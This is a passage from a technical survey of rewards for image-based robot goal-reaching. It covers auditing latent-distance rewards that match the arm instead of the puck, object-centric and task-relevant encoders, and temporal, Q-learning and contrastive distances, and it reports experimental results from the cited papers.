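The auditor now changes only the lamp, once with the puck on its target and once with it off. This gives four images, two under each lamp, which is enough to start. The embedding distance passes if every finished scene is closer to the goal than every unfinished one. In the earlier two-lamp example, the VAE with six coordinates fails and the VAE with 25 passes, because with 25 coordinates any squared-distance threshold between 3.8 and 8.0 separates the finished scenes from the unfinished ones. The auditor can repeat the test with a different tablecloth, and with the camera moved by a known amount.

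If the images pass, fresh episodes under the new lamp show whether the policy still works. If missed successes rise while the true success rate holds steady, the lamp has shifted the distance but the policy still works. If the true success rate falls, the policy itself performs worse under the new lamp.

### Doing this on a physical robot

A physical robot usually has no sensor for the puck, but its joint sensors measure the arm's pose, so only the puck's position needs extra measurement to find the object error; the arm error can be calculated directly. For ten or twenty episodes, a ruler is enough, as in RIG's test on a real arm. For longer runs, a second camera above the table, whose images the agent never receives, can record the puck's final position. Someone can then mark the puck's centre in each image and convert pixels to centimetres with a printed grid.

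Where success is easy to see, a person can label videos, but they should not see the latent distances while labelling. Luo and colleagues point out that their check before training needs labels for one pass of the initial policy, which was 120 to 512 episodes in their studies, whereas a single training run produced 5,040. To estimate only the false-match rate, a person can label a random sample of the episodes inside the threshold, although the estimate is less precise. If 20 of 30 labelled episodes are false matches, the confidence interval is 49% to 81%. If 6 of 10 are, it is 31% to 83%. *SOLE-R1* typically evaluates on ten real episodes, which is too few to estimate this rate precisely.

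Crossed images are easy to make by hand. The auditor tapes outlines on the table for several puck positions, stores a few arm poses in the controller and photographs each combination. Five puck positions and five arm poses give 25 images, enough for a first set of crossed ratios and a rough scatter plot. A linear probe needs more images, preferably a few hundred, and the taped positions serve as its labels. To relight the scene, the auditor needs only a second lamp.

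Retraining with the true reward is the hardest step to repeat elsewhere because it requires the puck's position throughout training. Luo and colleagues instead trained their drawer policies in simulation and ran them on a Franka arm for 120 trials per reward. The arm opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials after Robometer training and 10.0% after training on true completion, compared with 8.3% for the initial policy. The 14.2-point gap has an interval of roughly 4 to 25 points. The success rates, 17.5% and 20.0%, were too close to tell apart. A builder without a simulator can still compare one episode of a parked arm with one of a hand-steered push, which requires only the camera and the agent's own reward.

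## Repairing the encoder: representing objects and task-relevant features

If a probe can't find the puck in the embedding, or the crossed images show that a misplaced arm changes the embedding distance more than a misplaced puck does, the builder can replace the encoder. An object-centric encoder represents objects separately from the robot and the background, so the reward can leave the arm out. A task-relevant encoder is trained with a signal, such as the robot's own actions, that indicates which parts of the scene to keep. Most of the failures in both cases happen because something other than the user decides what counts as relevant.

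### Cutting the arm out of the image

The ROLL agent computes its reward from an image that shows only the object. In the hurdle tasks, it aligned the puck, whereas Skew-Fit aligned the arm. Wang and colleagues get the object-only image by subtraction, without needing the object detector that user-supplied masks require.

1. **Film the empty table.** The robot moves at random with no objects in view while the camera records 2,000 images.
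2. **Model the background.** A standard program from the OpenCV library learns which values each pixel normally takes. Pixels outside their normal range count as foreground. Since only the robot moves in these images, the foreground is the robot.
3. **Learn to recognise the robot.** A segmentation network trains on those foreground pixels as its labels, so nobody has to outline the arm by hand.
4. **Add the puck.** The foreground now contains the arm and the puck. The program deletes the pixels that the network assigns to the arm, which leaves the puck.

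The policy still has to know where the arm is to steer it, so ROLL uses two VAEs. The scene-VAE encodes the whole image to represent the current state for the policy. The object-VAE encodes cut-out images and supplies the goal and the reward, −‖z_t − z_g‖², where z_t and z_g are its encodings of the current and goal cut-outs. In the parked-arm example, this reward corresponds to the column that counts only the puck. The practice goals also come from the object-VAE, so they don't specify an arm pose.

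Cutting out the arm also frees coordinates in the embedding, so the six-coordinate linear VAE from the earlier example could use all six for the puck instead of one. But the puck must still meet the condition λ > βσ², which depends on its own variance. If it is too small or faint to do so, the embedding would omit it even when the image shows nothing else, unless blanking the table happens to increase its contrast. The pucks in ROLL's tests evidently met the condition, because the object-VAE's distance followed the true distance.

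The mask has to be very accurate when the object is small. If the segmentation network misses 3% of the 900-pixel arm in the earlier example, 27 arm pixels remain, which is more than the whole 25-pixel puck. An encoder trained on clean pictures of a puck might encode those leftover pixels as a puck, and the agent could then earn reward by moving its arm. Shahriar and colleagues saw an agent try to collect reward from false masks in this way.

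The network can also make the opposite mistake and delete the object, because it was trained only on images of an empty table. Wang and colleagues found that pasting artificial distractors into the training images helped. They made the distractors from masks of objects similar to the test objects, so this step used some advance knowledge of the objects, although they describe the method as needing none.

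Wang and colleagues could not test ROLL on a physical robot because the pandemic had closed their lab. They did run the segmentation on real images, adding a second background model, based on depth, to handle shadows and reflections. On a real robot, someone would have to place the object by hand to collect the object-VAE's training images. To reduce that work, they suggest shifting, rotating and cropping a smaller set of images.

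### When the arm hides the puck

When the arm covers the puck, the cut-out image is nearly empty. ROLL therefore passes each object embedding through an LSTM, a recurrent network whose output also depends on earlier frames. The network can then estimate where a hidden puck is from where it was a moment before. This relies on the puck moving smoothly and on the arm hiding it for only a few frames.

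To train the network for such cases, the program takes a recorded sequence of cut-out images, picks one at time t and deletes half of the object's pixels. It runs the network over the original and the damaged sequence, giving embeddings z_i and z_i*, and minimises

1/(T − t + 1) · Σ from i = t to T of ‖z_i − z_i*‖².

This matching loss is small only if the damaged frame, and every frame after it, gets the embedding it would have had without the damage. The object-VAE is trained with a similar term that does not use the history.

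Wang and colleagues then measured how well the embedding located a hidden puck. They deleted 85% of the puck's pixels in one frame, searched a large set of undamaged frames for the one with the closest embedding, and used the true distance between the puck's positions in the two frames as the error. They also trained the whole agent on Hurdle-Top with parts of the method removed.

| Version | Average error for a hidden puck | Learning on Hurdle-Top |
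|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network and matching loss | about 1 cm | Learned the task |
| Recurrent network, no matching loss | 2.2 cm | Slower, with very large differences between runs |
| Neither | 3.1 cm | Learned very poorly |
| Both, but with a whole-scene encoder for the reward | not tested | Did not learn at all |

An average error of 3.1 cm is most of the 4 cm tolerance used for the puck in this report's examples, so a reward from the plain object-VAE would often mislabel success or failure when the arm hides the puck. The poor learning in the third row suggests that these errors hurt training in practice, at least in a task where the arm covers the puck for most of the push.

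The test damaged one frame at a time. An arm parked on top of the puck would hide it for much longer than the training assumes, so the estimate would depend on increasingly old frames. A puck hidden in the goal photograph is a harder problem because a single photograph has no earlier frames. The user can avoid this by moving the arm before taking the picture, which doesn't change the goal because ROLL ignores the arm in the picture.

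The best weight for the object-VAE's matching term also depends on the task. In Hurdle-Top, the agent learned better as the weight increased. In Hurdle-Bottom, where the arm rarely hides the puck, a large weight made learning slightly worse. An intermediate weight worked well in both tasks.

### Matching objects by appearance

ROLL's mask doesn't separate objects from one another, so two pucks on a table appear in the same cut-out image and share one embedding. A large object can outweigh a small one in that embedding, just as the arm did. SMORL, the agent that Zadaianchuk and colleagues built, gives each object its own vector. It uses SCALOR, a model that learns from unlabelled video to split a scene into a background and a set of objects. For each object, SCALOR outputs one code for its appearance and another for its position and apparent size.

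When the user supplies a goal image, SCALOR splits that too, and each object in it becomes a sub-goal. The agent works on one for a fixed number of steps, then moves on to the next one that isn't yet in place. To compute the reward, the program finds the object in the current image whose appearance code is closest to the goal object's, and compares only the positions:

r = −‖where_k − where_g‖ if ‖what_k − what_g‖ < α, and a fixed penalty otherwise,

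where k is the best match. The arm can be one of the detected objects, so its pictured pose may become a sub-goal of its own. While the agent is working on a puck, though, it earns nothing for matching the arm.

The penalty applies when no object looks like the goal object, for instance because the arm is hiding it. With a penalty of 1, an agent whose puck is 1.4 units from its target does better by covering the puck than by leaving it in view, so the penalty should be larger than the greatest distance the table allows. Zadaianchuk and colleagues set it separately for each task, between 0.75 and 1.5.

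SCALOR tracks objects through a video by giving each one an identity number and carrying it from frame to frame, so the first version of the reward used the distance between the object with a given number and its target. This reward failed because SCALOR assumes that two objects can't be in the same place, but in a flat camera image an arm above a puck appears to be in the same place as the puck. The agent learned to hold its arm exactly over the puck until SCALOR gave the puck's number to the arm. It then moved its arm to the target and collected the reward.

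This is a false match produced by an object-centric reward. The embedding separated the objects, but the agent exploited the step that decides which object is which. Matching by appearance prevented this, because an arm doesn't look like a puck. In a plot of appearance codes from scenes with three objects, the objects and the arm formed separate clusters, and false detections with the colour of the table formed another small cluster.

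The objects in that plot had different colours. With two identical pucks, appearance isn't enough to tell which detection belongs to which sub-goal. A little noise could make the match jump from one puck to the other between frames, or assign the same puck to both sub-goals. The agent could then push one puck to each target in turn and count both as solved.

### How SMORL compared with whole-image rewards and a true-state agent

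Zadaianchuk and colleagues measured the average distance of the pucks from their targets at the end of an episode, leaving out the arm. In simulated pushing with fixed starting positions, SMORL performed about as well as the better of RIG and Skew-Fit. When the pucks started in random positions, it did significantly better than both. After a million steps on the two-puck version of this task, RIG showed no progress, while SMORL was still improving.

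On images, SMORL remained significantly worse than a standard algorithm that received the true positions. That algorithm was a strong baseline because the team had used more than 500 training runs to tune it for the harder task. They suspect that hidden pucks, missed detections, noisy codes and imperfect matching explain the gap.

When SMORL and the standard algorithm both received the objects' true positions, they performed similarly on two objects. With three or four, SMORL could still rearrange objects, but the standard algorithm failed to rearrange any. So part of SMORL's advantage comes from working on one object at a time, and a builder who changes only the encoder can't expect to get all of it. An agent trained on two pucks also worked with one, almost as well as an agent trained on one puck.

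Working on one object at a time assumes that the sub-goals don't interfere. If the second puck has to pass through the first one's position, the agent undoes its own work, and it can't choose a better order.

### Comparing whole sets of objects

*Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels* (2024) also represents the current and goal images as sets of vectors, one per entity, but its agent learns how the entities affect each other. A pretrained model extracts the sets from several camera views, so the agent can still see an object that is hidden from one camera. The policy and the Q-function are Transformers, which can process a set of any size and learn relations among its members.

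The reward uses the Chamfer distance, a standard way to compare two sets without first deciding which member corresponds to which. In its plain form, for a current set X and a goal set Y, it is

D(X, Y) = Σ over x of min over y of ‖x − y‖ + Σ over y of min over x of ‖x − y‖.

Each current object is matched to its nearest goal object, and each goal object to its nearest current one. Both directions are necessary. Suppose the targets are at 10 cm and 50 cm and the pucks are at 10 cm and 12 cm. The pucks are 0 and 2 cm from their nearest target, so the distances from pucks to targets sum to only 2 cm. The target at 50 cm is 38 cm from its nearest puck, which brings the total to 40 cm.

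If the vectors hold only positions, the distance to the goal is zero even when the red and blue pucks are on each other's targets. Adding colour to the vectors makes the distance positive. According to the paper, neither choice is right in general, because colour matters only when the goal depends on it. A user who wants "one puck in each corner" and a user who wants "the red one on the left" might supply the same picture.

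The robot is hard to represent this way because, according to the paper, a model can't easily learn from images alone that the robot is a single entity with several joints while the objects are separate things. That depends on how the scene moves. If an encoder splits the arm into six vectors and gives the puck one, a Chamfer distance over all seven would again favour the arm. The reward has to leave out the arm's vectors, which requires extra information to identify them.

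### What differs between now and the goal

The remaining methods train the embedding without looking for objects. They use a signal that is available without labels and is supposed to separate what is relevant to the task from what isn't.

*Goal-Aware Prediction* (Nair, Savarese and Finn, 2020) uses the difference between the current image and the goal image to identify what matters for the task. (This is Suraj Nair, not Ashvin Nair, who led the work on RIG.) An ordinary world model learns to predict the whole next image, including clutter irrelevant to the task. The paper's model, GAP, compresses the current image s_t and the goal image s_g into one vector and learns to reconstruct only the residual s_g − s_t. Anything that looks the same in both images contributes zero to the residual, so the embedding doesn't need to store it. The training data are 30-step clips of random movement, with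 the last frame of each clip used as its goal.

They also prove a result about which prediction errors a planner can afford. Let c₁ be the true cost of the best available action sequence, and let the planner choose the sequence with the lowest predicted cost. Its choice will cost at most c₁ + ε if the error on the best sequence is below ε and the error on every sequence i that is worse than c₁ + ε stays below

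(c_i − c₁) − ε.

The predicted cost of the best sequence is then always below c₁ + ε, and that of every bad sequence is above it, so the planner never picks a bad one. With c₁ = 10 and ε = 2, the prediction can be off by up to 18 for a sequence whose true cost is 30, but by only 1 for one whose true cost is 13. The model should therefore use its capacity on outcomes near the goal. GAP tends to do so because the residual shrinks and becomes easier to predict as the scene approaches the goal.

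Over 1,000 random action sequences in a simulated scene with three blocks, GAP had the highest average prediction error of the models compared, but by far the lowest error on the ten best sequences. In planning tests of 200 trials per task, it beat the alternatives, including RIG trained on the same data, by 10 to 20 percentage points on three of four tasks. The gain was clearest when the robot had to push two blocks. On real robot data, Nair, Savarese and Finn tested only prediction. GAP captured the motion of a small spoon that the standard model ignored, but a version without the residual predicted equally well.

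The theorem takes the planning objective as given. If the distance between images favours the arm, a model that predicts that distance accurately near the goal will still lead the planner to match the arm. The arm remains in the residual, where it still outweighs the puck by 36 to 1 in the 84 by 84 pixel example. GAP usefully removes a cluttered but motionless table, but it barely changes the imbalance between arm and puck. The planner also adds up the distance over all 15 predicted steps, so a detour raises the total, as it did for the agent with the parked arm.

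Changing the lamp also changes the residual, as it did the pixel error. Nair, Savarese and Finn expect GAP to work less well in scenes with changing light or moving distractors, and suggest that a person would have to indicate which kinds of change matter.

### The actions that led to the picture

Yu, Shevchuk and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Visuomotor Control through Distributional Planning Networks*, start from the observation that any sequence of actions, even a random one, correctly solves the problem of reaching the state it ended in. A robot's random movements therefore supply endless solved goal-reaching problems. The method treats image features as relevant if they help to recover the actions that led to the image.

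The encoder is trained by planning on recorded clips. The program encodes a clip's first and last images and starts from a random plan. It uses a learned model to predict the embedding the plan would lead to, and improves the plan by gradient descent to bring that prediction closer to the embedding of the last image. It then compares the planned actions with those the robot took, and adjusts the encoder, the prediction model and the planner's step sizes so that planning would recover the robot's actions more accurately. An encoder trained this way has to arrange its embedding so that reducing the distance to the goal leads to the right actions.

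Because many different action sequences can end in the same scene, a network that predicted one would learn an average of them, which might reach nothing. Yu and colleagues instead add random variables to the planner, so it can sample different plans, and train it with a variational objective like the VAE's. They keep only the encoder for later learning and reward the agent with

r = −exp(L),

where L is a distance between the two embeddings that is roughly quadratic when small and linear when large. The reward is −1 at a perfect match. They report that robots learned reaching, pushing and rope-bending from images with this reward, in three simulated settings and two physical ones.

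Lighting and camera exposure have no connection with the robot's actions, so training favors dropping them from the encoding. It favors keeping the arm, which the actions control most directly. If the hand moves in 5 cm steps and ends 20 cm to the right, its final position is enough to work out the net movement, and the puck adds no information unless the hand touched it. If the hand makes a detour, pushes the puck and returns, the encoder needs to represent the puck, because the hand's final position alone would suggest that nothing happened. So only clips with contact push the encoder to represent the puck, and random movement produces few of them.

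### The robot's own joint readings

*Back to Parsimonious Latents* (Fu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) builds a world model, TC-WM, on a frozen DINOv2 encoder and uses the robot's sensor readings as a training signal. A single linear layer compresses the DINOv2 features and the sensor readings into a much shorter vector. The model trains on four losses at once. Three train it to predict the next vector, predict the robot's next sensor readings, and reconstruct the original features. The fourth, an alignment loss, ties part of the vector to the robot's current state.

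L_align = −log [ exp(sim(z, p)/τ) / Σ over p′ of exp(sim(z, p′)/τ) ]

Here z is that part of the vector after a small transformation, p is the robot's transformed state at the same moment, and the p′ are candidate states in the training batch. The loss is low when z resembles its own p more than it resembles the other candidates. The part not tied to the robot's state can store everything else, and the reconstruction loss requires it to do so to some extent.

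On the Lift task, where a simulated arm must lift a cube, both planning success and image quality collapsed when the reconstruction loss was removed. Removing the losses that involve the robot's state reduced success but left image quality mostly intact. Replacing the learned layer with a random one of the same kind also worked badly in the three manipulation tasks, so the gain doesn't come only from shortening the vector.

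Fu and colleagues call a representation task-centric if it preserves the robot's current state and is sufficient to predict its future state. In the manipulation tasks, that state has 43 numbers, all describing the robot: the positions and velocities of seven joints, the sines and cosines of the joint angles, the hand's pose and the gripper's fingers. The object's pose is used only as a reference for evaluation. A light cube on a table has almost no effect on the arm's motion until the gripper touches it, so a vector that left the cube out would nearly satisfy the definition. Reconstructing the DINOv2 features keeps the cube in the representation, but gives it no more importance than any other part of the picture.

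They prove that under certain assumptions, including that training has reduced the alignment loss far enough, the aligned part recovers the underlying physical factors up to a linear transformation and a shift. Their test on Lift falls well short of this. A linear readout of the aligned part, which is 64 numbers long, explained 59% of the variance in the robot's state, compared with 53% without the alignment loss. The other 192 numbers, which were supposed to hold the remainder, explained 68%. The robot's state is therefore spread over the whole vector. The planning cost also covers the whole vector, since it is the squared distance to the goal's vector.

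The results that look best for objects come from the three manipulation tasks, where only TC-WM beat DINO-WM throughout. The planner in those tasks was a generative model, trained on 200 human demonstrations per task, that proposes future vectors resembling the demonstrations and converts them into actions. It doesn't search for actions that minimise the distance to the goal, so these results don't test that distance. In the maze, wall and Push-T tasks, where the planner did minimise it, TC-WM was roughly level with the strongest alternative.

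To make the encoder represent the object, a builder can change the signal used for alignment. Fu and colleagues note that the alignment loss could also use poses from a tracking program. Aligning part of the vector with the puck's tracked position, then computing the cost from that part alone, would make the method target the puck. The tracker would be needed only during training, but it would have to locate the puck correctly in that data, which brings back the difficulties of masks and matching.

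### Goals that the repairs leave out

Some goals involve information that a repaired encoder discards. Yu and colleagues argue that an object's location is not enough for tasks such as bending a rope, where success depends on shape. In SMORL, the "where" code consists of a centre and a size. Shape belongs to the appearance code, which the reward uses only to find the right object. A rope in the right place with the wrong bend would therefore earn nearly the full reward, or the fixed penalty if the bend changed its appearance too much. In neither case would the reward guide the agent towards the right shape. The same problem arises with a T-shaped block at the wrong angle.

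ROLL's object-VAE can represent a bend or an angle because it encodes the object's whole outline. But Wang and colleagues freeze it before the agent starts to practise, so it learns only from the pictures it gets before then. If those pictures showed only a straight rope in many places, they would teach it about the rope's position, so someone would also have to bend the rope for some of them.

ROLL also can't follow the arm-posture goals in the cube-and-box benchmark, because it deletes the arm from the goal image. SMORL could treat the arm as one more object to move, but a single position only loosely constrains the pose of a seven-jointed arm. Goals that involve the background are no easier. If the agent had to switch on a kitchen light, the lamp would push most pixels out of their normal range, and ROLL's background model would classify the entire room as a new object.

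The signals used by GAP, the planning networks and TC-WM also depend on how often objects move in the training data. If the puck moves in one clip out of 20, it is absent from GAP's residual in the other 19, and a small encoder can reduce its loss further by describing the arm more precisely. The embedding may then lack the puck's position, with no sign of a problem in the training losses. Recording more contact or choosing clips in which the object moves addresses this more directly than using a larger network.

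The auditor can test for all of this with the crossed images from the audit, after adding a few scenes for the method in use. Each new scene is the finished scene with a change the user would notice.

| Change to the finished scene | Where the distance may fail to respond |
|---|---|
| The red and blue pucks trade places | A set distance that compares positions only |
| The arm covers the target and the puck is elsewhere | A cut-out image with a faulty robot mask, or objects tracked by number |
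| The block keeps its centre but turns by 90° | Matching by appearance with a reward for position |
| The puck moves and the arm keeps its pictured pose | An embedding trained on the robot's actions or joint readings |

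## Replacing visual similarity with the number of steps to the goal

An encoder that leaves out the arm needs some signal that the arm doesn't matter. Measuring the distance to the goal as the number of steps the agent still needs to get there avoids this requirement. A misplaced arm adds little to the distance because it can cross the table in a few steps. A misplaced object adds more, because the arm has to travel to it, push it and perhaps travel back. Mendonca and colleagues gave their agent LEXA this temporal distance for that reason, and LEXA achieved about six times as many kitchen goals with it as with cosine distance.

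### An arm 5 steps away and a puck 40 steps away

The hand and puck are again on a line, this time on a table one metre long, and the hand moves 5 cm per step. The goal picture shows the hand at 0 cm and the puck at 100 cm. The episode starts with the hand at 25 cm and the puck at 60 cm, so the hand is 5 steps from its pictured position. If the hand were already there, the rest of the task would take 40 steps, 20 to reach the puck and push it to its target and 20 to return.

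The table compares the exact step count with the image distance from the parked-arm example, D = 3 · |hand − 0| + |puck − 100|, which weights arm error three times as heavily as puck error.

| Scene | Hand (cm) | Puck (cm) | D | Steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25 | 60 | 115 | 35 |
| Hand parked in its pictured pose | 0 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Hand reaches the puck | 60 | 60 | 220 | 28 |
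| Puck reaches its target | 100 | 100 | 300 | 20 |
| Puck on target, hand 5 steps from its pose | 25 | 100 | 75 | 5 |
| Finished | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

D is 40 when the agent parks the hand and ignores the puck, and 75 when it delivers the puck but stops 5 steps short of the pictured pose, so D ranks parking as closer to the goal. The step count reverses this order, because the parked hand is 40 steps from the goal and the delivered puck is 5. Parking also leaves the agent more steps from the goal than it was at the start, while each step of the correct route lowers the count by one. An agent rewarded with the negative step count therefore gets more reward by pushing the puck from the first step.

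These counts are exact, but a real agent has to estimate them from images, and some estimation errors can bring back the arm's advantage.

### Regression on the time between two frames

The most direct method is dynamical distance learning (DDL), which Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, introduced. For a policy π, they define the distance from scene s to scene s′ as the average number of steps the policy took between them, over episodes that contain both:

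d^π(s, s′) = E[ j − i | s_i = s, s_j = s′, j ≥ i ].

To learn it, the program picks two frames from one episode and trains a network to predict how many steps separate them, minimising

½ · (d(s_i, s_j) − (j − i))².

The agent's reward at each step is the negative distance to the goal. Training alternates between improving the policy and refitting the distance estimate on the policy's recent episodes. A physical robot hand with nine joints learned this way to turn a valve by 180° from 32 by 32 pixel images in eight hours. A person helped ten times by picking the preferred scene from a few candidates. The hand did about as well as when it was trained on a hand-designed reward that used the true valve angle.

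The definition counts only attempts that reach the goal. Suppose one route takes two steps but drops the object off the table nine times out of ten, and another takes three steps and never fails. The attempts that drop the object are left out of the average, so the risky route scores 2, against 3 for the safe route. Hartikainen and colleagues deal with this by adding up the distance over the whole episode, which penalises the agent for every step it spends far from the goal after an accident. An agent that minimised only the distance at each step failed to learn the valve task in simulation. The simulator had no randomness, and they write that they don't fully understand the failure.

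LEXA fits its distance to rollouts that its achiever policy performs inside the world model. The network compares predicted image embeddings ê and learns

d(ê_t, ê_{t+k}) ≈ k / H,

where H is the length of an imagined rollout. Two frames of one rollout are never more than H steps apart, so the network would have no basis for judging a goal beyond that range. Mendonca and colleagues therefore add negative samples, in which the second image comes from a different trajectory, and label them with the maximum distance. Their default share of negatives is 10%. Without negatives, the agent learned the block tasks more slowly and did worse on the hardest ones. Fitting the distance to real episodes instead of imagined ones also lowered success slightly.

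On Skew-Fit's pushing task, LEXA with temporal distance left the puck 2.3 cm from its target on average, less than half of Skew-Fit's error. LEXA also explores better, so the improvement can't be due to temporal distance alone.

The maximum distance weakens the argument from the worked example. If the maximum, H, is 15 steps, an arm 5 steps away scores 0.33 and a puck 40 steps away scores 1, so the ratio of the puck's score to the arm's falls from 8 to 3. Moving the puck from 40 steps away to 20 doesn't change its score, because both distances exceed the maximum. While the puck is that far away, the agent depends on its value function, which estimates rewards beyond the end of the rollout.

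### Q-learning towards the shortest route

Frame separation records how long the policy took, which can be much longer than necessary. A hand that steps left or right at random needs 25 steps on average to get five steps away from where it began. MBOLD, the planner from *Model-Based Visual Planning with Self-Supervised Functional Distances*, estimates the shortest route instead. It gives a reward of 1 when the next image is the goal image and 0 otherwise, and ends the episode there. With a discount factor γ, the best achievable Q-value is then

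Q(s, a, g) = γ^d(s, a, g), so d(s, a, g) = log_γ Q(s, a, g),

where d is the number of steps left after action a. Training moves Q towards 1 if the step reached the goal, and otherwise towards γ times the best Q-value available from the next image. Because the update always takes the best next action, it can find a short route in recordings that wander.

Two random images almost never match exactly, so the choice of practice goals matters. Half of MBOLD's goals are later frames from the same episode. The other half are the frames described earlier, in which the arm has nearly the same pose but the objects have probably moved.

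The experiments tested the distance inside a planner trained on 10,000 episodes of random movement, changing only the cost function and keeping the prediction model and search fixed. The Q-learning distance beat the latent distance of a VAE and a regression on frame separation in every simulated pushing task, and it also beat pixel error on the harder ones. With the Q-learning distance, the planner moved a single object to within 5 cm of its target in 55.2% of trials. Choosing each action by its Q-value, without the planner, reduced success to 19.2%. The distance was much better for ranking outcomes 13 steps ahead than for choosing a single action.

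Hartikainen and colleagues had found the reverse. In their simulated valve task, regression worked and a distance learned with Q-learning-style updates failed, both from images and from true positions. The difference probably comes from the data. DDL refits its distance to fresh episodes from an improving policy, so the number of frames between two states approaches the length of the shortest route. MBOLD had only fixed, random recordings, in which regression learns the length of a random path instead. Someone with a fixed dataset therefore has more reason to choose Q-learning.

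Q-learning also has a limited range. The experiments used γ = 0.8, which gives a Q-value of 0.33 at 5 steps, 0.012 at 20 steps and 0.0001 at 40 steps. A network error of 0.01 would hide the difference between a puck 20 steps away and one 40 steps away.

### Contrastive and value-based distances

Contrastive learning replaces the step count with a classification problem. Zheng, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Contrastive RL*, train a network to tell a frame g⁺ that came later in the same episode from a frame g⁻ drawn at random. The score is the inner product of two embeddings, f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a) · ψ(g), and with σ as the logistic function, training maximises

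E[log σ(f(s, a, g⁺))] + E[log(1 − σ(f(s, a, g⁻)))].

The best possible score is the logarithm of p(g | s, a) / p(g), which measures how much more likely g is after this action than in general. Nearer future frames count for more, so the score tends to fall as the goal gets further away in time.

Zheng and colleagues call the failure this report describes "the arm matching problem". In a simulated task that required pushing a block and opening a drawer, earlier agents put the arm where the goal picture showed it and left the block behind. The researchers also scored a scene with the gripper in its pictured position and the object in the wrong place. GC-IQL, which learns a goal-conditioned value function from recorded data, gave this scene a high value, while their contrastive critic gave it a low one. The comparison covers a single scene, so it doesn't measure how often either network makes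 the mistake, but it shows that a value function trained to predict goal-reaching can produce a false match.

They suggest that the contrastive loss picks out hard negatives. They train on batches of 2,048 examples, and each example's true future frame serves as a negative for the others. If the arm had 100 distinguishable poses, about 20 of the 2,047 negatives would share the true frame's pose by chance, and the model could distinguish those from the true frame only by the objects.

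The agent matched or beat the other agents on four of five simulated manipulation tasks. On a physical WidowX arm, it succeeded in six of ten trials on each of two tasks, placing a spoon and pushing a can, while the other agents made no progress. It did worse than GC-IQL and simple imitation on a task where the block hid the drawer handle.

Zheng and colleagues also retrieved the recorded frames nearest to points on a straight line between the start and goal embeddings. With a VAE's embeddings, the object moved across these frames without the arm touching it. With the contrastive embeddings, the arm first moved away from its pictured position and then carried the object into place, which is the detour the puck example requires.

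Other methods build the value into the encoder, so that a plain distance between embeddings estimates progress. *Temporal-Distance-JEPA* (Bai and Xiong, 2026; cited earlier as *Progress-JEPA*) reviews several. VIP learns an embedding that changes smoothly over time and uses its distance to the goal image as a reward. LIV extends this to goals given in words, and TLDR uses temporal distances to choose practice goals and train policies. Zheng and colleagues found that imitation policies built on frozen VIP features did worse than the contrastive agent on four of five tasks, but they did not test VIP's distance as a reward. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) applies the idea to planning by training a world model's encoder so that the Euclidean distance between two embeddings equals the negative value of reaching one from the other.

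### Step counts as planning costs

Planners that use frozen world models can perform much better with a temporal cost function, as *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* found for distant goals in TwoRoom. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that most planners, despite very different search methods, came close to perfect success on TwoRoom goals 25 steps away when a learned value function served as the cost function.

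Yu and Ye (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, explain why the usual latent distance stops helping far from the goal. The average squared distance between two embeddings k steps apart is

D(k) = B(k) − 2q(k),

where q measures how strongly the two embeddings vary together and B collects the terms that depend on each separately. In recordings from two navigation tasks, B hardly changed with k, and q levelled off as the frames grew farther apart. Past that point, an extra step adds almost nothing to the distance.

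Their remedy is a small network that learns only the order of frames. From one episode it takes an anchor frame z_t, a nearer frame k steps later and a farther frame another Δ steps on, and minimises

max(0, m + d(z_t, z_{t+k}) − d(z_t, z_{t+k+Δ})).

The loss is zero once the farther frame is at least m farther away. The encoder and predictor of the world model, LeWorldModel, stay frozen. The table gives the average success rate over three seeds, with 50 tasks per environment.

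| Environment | Latent distance | Learned order, final states scored | Learned order, every state scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze (a four-legged robot in a maze) | 18.0% | 58.7% | 48.3% |
| FourRoom (navigation) | 40.7% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| Push-T | 40.0% | 51.3% | 42.0% |
| Cube | 32.0% | 63.3% | 4.0% |

The 4% on Cube shows that a temporal cost can still penalise a detour. With an exact step count, every step of the shortest route lowers the cost, so scoring the whole route would not penalise a detour. Yu and Ye suggest that their learned distance stays large while the gripper approaches the cube and prepares to grasp it, so a planner that sums the cost over every predicted state avoids those movements. Scoring only the endpoint removes the problem. The 63.3% should be read with some caution, because their Cube planner also started with a look-ahead of two model steps instead of the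 baseline's four.

The loss is also weak for pushing because it compares two later frames with one earlier frame, whereas a planner compares several possible scenes with one later goal. The learned distance is the same in both directions, like the graph cost with its two-way links.

Bai and Xiong use a directed cost, so the cost from one frame to another can differ from the cost in the reverse direction. Their network is trained so that the cost from frame i to a later frame j matches j − i and the cost to frames from other episodes exceeds a margin. On Push-T, replacing the directed form with a symmetric one lowered success with the temporal cost from 69.3% to 55.3%.

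### When the better clock is the worse cost

Bai and Xiong found the clearest evidence against temporal distance on Push-T as well. On held-out pairs of demonstration frames, their learned temporal cost had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the number of steps between the frames, compared with 0.79 for the same model's latent distance. Yet the planner succeeded in 69.0% of episodes with the temporal cost and 86.0% with the latent distance.

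With the temporal cost, nearly all the failures came after the pusher had touched the block. These failures averaged 14.3 of 50 episodes, compared with 6.0 for the latent distance. Bai and Xiong conclude that lining up the block's position and angle needs the local geometry that the latent distance preserves. Switching from the temporal cost to the latent distance once the pusher came near the block raised success only to 77.6%.

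A correlation measured on demonstrations is a weak test because every frame in a demonstration is on the way to its goal. A planner has to compare states that the demonstrations may not contain, such as a block that is slightly askew and one that is slightly off centre.

Yu and Ye improved on Push-T from 40.0% to 51.3%. Their goals were 75 steps away, and Bai and Xiong's were probably nearer, since planning with the plain latent distance already reached most of them. Both results fit the earlier finding that latent distance works close to the goal and fails far from it. Temporal training also helped Bai and Xiong's model when the planner used only the latent distance. On Cube, the temporally trained model then succeeded in 82.2% of episodes, compared with 68.0% for LeWorldModel.

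Temporal distance has a similar limit with body poses, on which LEXA did better using cosine distance. Mendonca and colleagues note that the agent has to learn temporal distance from scratch, which slows training. Step counts are also coarse. If a robot can correct any joint within two steps, a nearly perfect pose and a mediocre one are both about two steps from the goal.

On Reacher, the two-link arm task, Bai and Xiong's temporal cost reached 97.0% success and the latent distance 95.0%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. Their planner combined the cost of the final state with the average cost over the route. When the planner scored only the final state, success with the temporal cost dropped to 74%, compared with 86% for LeWorldModel's latent distance.

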